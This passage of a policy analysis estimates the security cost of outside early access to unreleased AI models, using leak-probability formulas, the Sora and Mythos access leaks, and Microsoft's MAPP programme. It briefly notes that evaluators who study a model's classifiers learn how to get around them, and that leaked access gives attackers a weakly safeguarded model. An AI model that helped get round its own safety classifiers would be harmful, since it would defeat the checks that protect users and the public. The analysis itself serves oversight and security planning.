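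A third party independent of the evaluator and the developer could also hold the logs of prompts and answers. The September paper mentions a similar arrangement, escrow, for evaluators' notes, which would be released only on agreed conditions. The developer would see who was using the model and how heavily, and could ask to read the logs' contents if something looked wrong.

An outside organization holding the logs would need excellent security, because it would store evaluators' secret questions and the outputs of unreleased models in one place. Automatic checks would still have to run during the test, since reviewing logs afterward can't stop an attack. A court might also demand the logs, just as a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

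## Does early access add a security cost of its own?

Early access adds only the harm that would not occur if the developer kept the model internal until its general release. Some of the harm from a leak would have happened anyway. For example, someone who made a fake video through the artists' page in November 2024 could have made much the same one 13 days later, when OpenAI released Sora.

By this definition, Anthropic's unsecured drafts don't count, because no outsider with early access exposed them. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't count either, because it began in OpenAI's own tests. Damage from an outside evaluator's test counts only if the developer would not have run the same test itself. If the developer never releases the model, all the harm outsiders do with it counts, because they could not have used it without early access.

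### The chance of a leak

Suppose n people have access, and each leaks it with probability p, independently of the others. One person keeps the access private with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 300 people, about the size of the Sora artist programme, this gives the same 26% as before if p is 0.1%, and 95% if p is 1%. For 40 organisations with 25 users each, the chance is 63% if p is 0.1%, because p applies to each of the 1,000 people who can log in rather than to each organisation.

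The assumption that users leak independently is doubtful, since colleagues who share an office or a grievance may leak together, as the Sora protesters did. In the extreme case, where the 25 users at each of the 40 organisations either all leak or all don't, there are 40 independent decisions instead of 1,000. The chance of a leak then falls from 63% to 4%, but a leak would involve 25 logins at once. A shared technical weakness raises the chance of a leak. If a service fails to check which models a login may open, as seems to have happened with Mythos, every login becomes riskier, and an estimate of p that considers only people's honesty will be too low.

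Nobody knows p for any of these programmes. Sora had one leak among some 300 people, which suggests about 0.3%, but a single event is compatible with anything from roughly 0.01% to 1.8%. Sora is also a biased sample, because its programme became famous for leaking, while programmes that never leaked attract no attention. However, some leaks never come to light, which would make the estimate too low.

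Longer access also raises the chance of a leak. If each artist had a 0.1% chance of leaking in any given month, the chance of at least one leak over the programme's nine months would be 93%.

### The harm if one happens

Let D be the number of days the leaked access lasts, and L the number of days from the start of the leak until general release. Let e be the daily harm people do with the leaked access, and r the daily harm the same people could do with the released product. The added harm is

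e × min(D, L) + (e − r) × max(0, D − L)

The first part covers the days before release, when these people would otherwise have had no access, so all the harm is extra. The second part covers any days after release when the leaked access continues. On those days, only the harm beyond what the public version allows is extra, and it may be large if the leaked version has fewer safeguards.

For the Sora page, L was 13. The page worked for about three hours, so D was about 0.125 and the added harm was about 0.125e, or an eighth of a day's leaked use. If the page had stayed up until the launch, the added harm would have been 13e, about a hundred times as much.

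For Mythos, D was at least 14. L is less clear, because Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview generally. If Claude Fable 5, the guarded model Anthropic released on 9 June, counts as the general release, L was 63. In that case, the added harm was 14e, or more if the access lasted longer than the reports show.

For a model that its developer never releases, L has no limit and the second part of the formula disappears, so the added harm is e × D however long the leak lasts. For Mythos, a two-week leak again gives 14e, so the release date makes no difference, but it would matter for a longer leak. A 100-day leak would add 63e + 37(e − r) if Fable 5 counts as the release, and 100e if there is no release. If Fable 5's safeguards reduced r to a tenth of e, the first figure would be about 96e, so a well-guarded release would hardly reduce the harm from leaked access to an unguarded model.

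Nobody has measured e or r for any model. The results therefore can't show that the Mythos leak was 112 times as harmful as the Sora leak, because e differed between the two. Fortune (2026) described only a handful of users in the Mythos leak, and they reportedly built websites, so the actual e may have been close to zero. But a developer planning a programme doesn't know who will get in, so it has to consider the average e over everyone who might. A single skilled criminal could account for most of that average.

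The formula also treats every day of a leak as equally harmful. An intruder who wants to break into a particular company may get what they need on the first day, in which case ending the leak after one week instead of two would prevent very little harm. Any damage an exploit does after the leak has ended counts toward e for the day the model wrote the exploit.

### Why the cost could be large

Missing safeguards are the clearest reason to expect early access to add a security risk. They make e higher than r, so the general release does not make the leak harmless. This argument is much weaker when customers and artists test a model close to the final product.

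Evaluators also learn things that remain useful to an attacker after launch. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can retrain a model and study its classifiers will learn how to get around them. Cancelling the evaluator's login doesn't remove that knowledge, which stays dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness. Charnock and colleagues also warn that people who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This would mainly hurt the developer that loses its secrets, and the public has much less reason to worry about it.

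Leaked access could also give a head start to attackers, who need only one unfixed flaw. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, argued that Mythos had cut the time defenders have to install a fix from days to a few hours, though she gave no measurement for this. She also asked what would have happened if the intruders had been criminals. She cited a Cloud Security Alliance briefing, which more than 250 security leaders helped to write. It argued that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty, and that defenders struggle to decide which ones are dangerous and to fix them in time.

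The danger of an attacker's head start depends on who else has the model. Many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for weeks before the group got in, so an attacker in the group's place would have shortened the defenders' lead without getting ahead of them. A leak from an evaluator months earlier, before any defender had access, would have been worse. This is a problem for early testing, which gives outsiders the least guarded version of a model when nobody else can prepare for it.

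### Why it could be small

Most early access is short. If a model is three weeks from general release, the first part of the formula can't exceed 21e, and if the released product will be about as capable as the early version and no better guarded, the second part is close to zero. This argument works for an ordinary launch but not for a restricted release, which may have no end date.

A developer that keeps the weights can also make D small by cancelling the credential, but only once it notices the leak, and the most dangerous intruders try hardest to stay hidden.

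Developers also have internal leaks, which keeping outsiders away would not prevent. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, citing five people familiar with the matter, that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about weak internal controls since before ChatGPT launched. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many of its projects. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. One of its executives had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August.

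If a developer has 2,000 employees who can use an unreleased model, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking access, the first formula gives an 86% chance of at least one leak. Inviting 300 equally reliable outsiders raises that only to 90%. These figures slightly understate the risk added by early access, because a second leak can do further harm. The expected number of leaks rises by 15%, from 2 to 2.3.

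But employees and outsiders seem to leak different things. The accusations at OpenAI concern documents and conversations, and most of the disclosure leaks of 2026 also came from inside the developers. Access leaks have mostly come through outsiders. Sora, Mythos Preview and the Mistral model all got out through people who worked at other organisations or for themselves, and LLaMA probably did too. The record is incomplete, since an employee who lent a login to a friend might never make the news. Still, it suggests that early access adds little to the risk that facts about a model get out, but much to the risk that strangers use it.

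### Subtracting the harm that testing prevents

Some of the outsiders whose early access creates this risk also help reduce the harm the model does later. Charnock and colleagues consider what would happen if outsiders got no access before release. The security risk would be at its lowest, but evaluators could test only the finished product. The product's safeguards might keep them from seeing what the model can do, and its limits on requests might leave them with too little data. They could miss a dangerous ability, or find it only after the public already had access to it.

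Let b be the daily harm that testing prevents after release, and T the number of days the public uses the model. Early access prevents more harm than it is expected to add if b × T is greater than the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm a leak adds. With the 63% chance from the example with 40 organisations, a leak that adds 14e, as with Mythos, and a model in use for a year, testing has to prevent daily harm of only about 2.4% of e. An ordinary product can meet that threshold easily, because a handful of intruders use the leaked version for two weeks, while a fix to the safeguards may affect millions of users every day. The threshold could be hard to meet for a model that can attack power stations, if the intruders are people who would use it for that.

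The value b includes only the harm that outside testing prevents beyond what the developer's own tests would prevent. It excludes faults that staff would have found anyway and faults that the developer hears about but ignores.

It also makes more sense to do this subtraction separately for each group of outsiders. OpenAI credits its red teamers with most of the specific repairs to Sora's safeguards, but the leak came from the artists. The safety benefit of red teaming therefore can't justify the risk of inviting 300 artists, though the artists' own contribution might. In the Mythos case, the group got in through a contractor that evaluated models, while the benefit, the flaws that Glasswing partners found, came from a different programme.

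Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often pay for outside assessments that no law requires. Those payments show that the companies expect to gain, but they are weaker evidence that everyone else will. If a model leaks and a stranger uses it to attack a hospital, the developer doesn't bear all the harm. The developer doesn't receive all the benefit of a safer model either, so it could invite too few testers as easily as too many.

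### What Microsoft's experience suggests

AI early-access programmes are too new and too secretive to show how often such leaks happen. Microsoft has a longer record because it has given security companies early details of flaws in its software since 2008, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP).

Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the team behind the programme, explained why. When Microsoft publishes its monthly fixes, attackers compare the old and new software to find the flaws, then attack customers who haven't installed the update. Security companies used to race them to do the same analysis. Advance notice lets these companies have protections ready when the fixes come out. Partners get a technical description of each flaw, instructions for recognising an attack, and a sample file that triggers the flaw without doing damage. They sign confidentiality agreements, and Microsoft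 tries to give them only as much time as they need, in case the information leaks.

The risk resembles that of Project Glasswing because information meant for defence also helps attackers. Red Hot Cyber (2025) estimated that the programme had about 100 partners, including around a dozen Chinese companies.

The one leak Microsoft has confirmed came in 2012. On 13 March it fixed a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature, which lets people control a computer from elsewhere. Two days later it learned of public code that could crash machines without the fix, and Microsoft (2012) acknowledged that the details appeared to match what it had given its partners. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised a piece of the code's data as his own work, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Microsoft then removed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement (Wee,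 2012). SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* reported that the company had leaked proof-of-concept code, a program that demonstrates a flaw.

The public code appeared after the fix, when attackers could already study the update themselves. The harm from publishing it falls under the second part of the formula, e − r, and is whatever attackers gained by skipping that analysis. Someone may have shared the code privately before then, but no such use is known.

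Later suspicions were more serious but remain unproven. In 2021 hackers compromised tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server, and Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details. In July 2025 attackers broke into more than 400 systems through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported that Microsoft had notified partners of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempted attacks on 7 July, a day before it published the fix.

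Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative said "a leak happened here somewhere" in an interview with The Register, quoted by Slashdot. The timing is suspicious, but partners were not the only outsiders who knew about the attack. A researcher had demonstrated it in May at a hacking contest run by Childs's organisation. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable noted that another researcher had reproduced the attack with help from Google's Gemini, so attackers might have worked it out for themselves. They would have had to do so without seeing the fix, which wasn't out yet.

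Even if a partner did leak the details, the leak can't explain all the damage. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025) reported that attackers had found a way around the fix, and that security firms noticed the surge in attacks about ten days after it was released. Customers would have been exposed to those attacks even if there had been no early warning programme.

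Microsoft responded by limiting what it tells partners in countries, including China, where companies must report flaws to the government, a spokesman told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). A company might take this precaution on suspicion alone, so the change doesn't confirm that Beijing was passing Microsoft's information to its hackers, although FDD, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) that it appeared to. Microsoft would not disclose the state of its investigation, and China denied involvement.

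Under the current rules, these partners receive general information six hours before a fix is released, but no proof-of-concept code. Other partners get 24 hours' or five days' notice, and an invited group helps test the guidance (Microsoft). Alibaba and Baidu are still on the published list of partners, so Microsoft has not excluded all Chinese companies.

If Microsoft had about 100 partners throughout, one confirmed leak in 17 years would be a rate of about 0.06% per partner per year. Adding the two suspected leaks raises it to 0.18%. At those rates, 40 organisations would have a 2% to 7% chance of at least one leak in a year. The earlier figure of 63% assumed a 0.1% risk per user, or about 2.5% for an organisation with 25 users, which is about 40 times Microsoft's confirmed rate.

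The Microsoft rate is probably too low for AI programmes. It counts only the leaks that someone noticed, and Auriemma could recognise the 2012 leak because the code was public and contained his own work. A partner that quietly passed details to a spy agency would leave much less evidence. There is also more to gain from a leaked Glasswing login, because its user can keep asking the model to find new flaws, while MAPP partners receive information about particular ones. Microsoft's programme is riskier in one respect, since Microsoft can't withdraw a description of a flaw the way a developer can cancel a login.

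Experts disagree about whether the programme is worth the risk. Van Horenbeeck, who was responsible for it, wrote that its benefits "far outweigh the risks". Security Conversations' *Microsoft should suspend (then rethink) MAPP* (2021) reported that Ben Hawkes of Google's Project Zero, a team that finds flaws and alerts companies such as Microsoft, thought the balance favoured attackers. Neither statement included figures. The newsletter called for Microsoft to suspend the two tiers with the earliest access, and relayed a suggestion by the security expert Katie Moussouris to go back to 24 hours' notice for everyone.

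Microsoft now collects some of the evidence needed to answer this question. Within 30 days of each monthly update, partners must report which flaws they protected customers against and provide data on how those protections performed. AI developers could ask their early users for similar data, such as how many faults they found and how many the developer fixed before release. Microsoft's shorter notice periods would be harder to copy. A security company can write a detection rule in a few hours, but an evaluator who got a new model six hours before launch could do little more than run a few existing tests.
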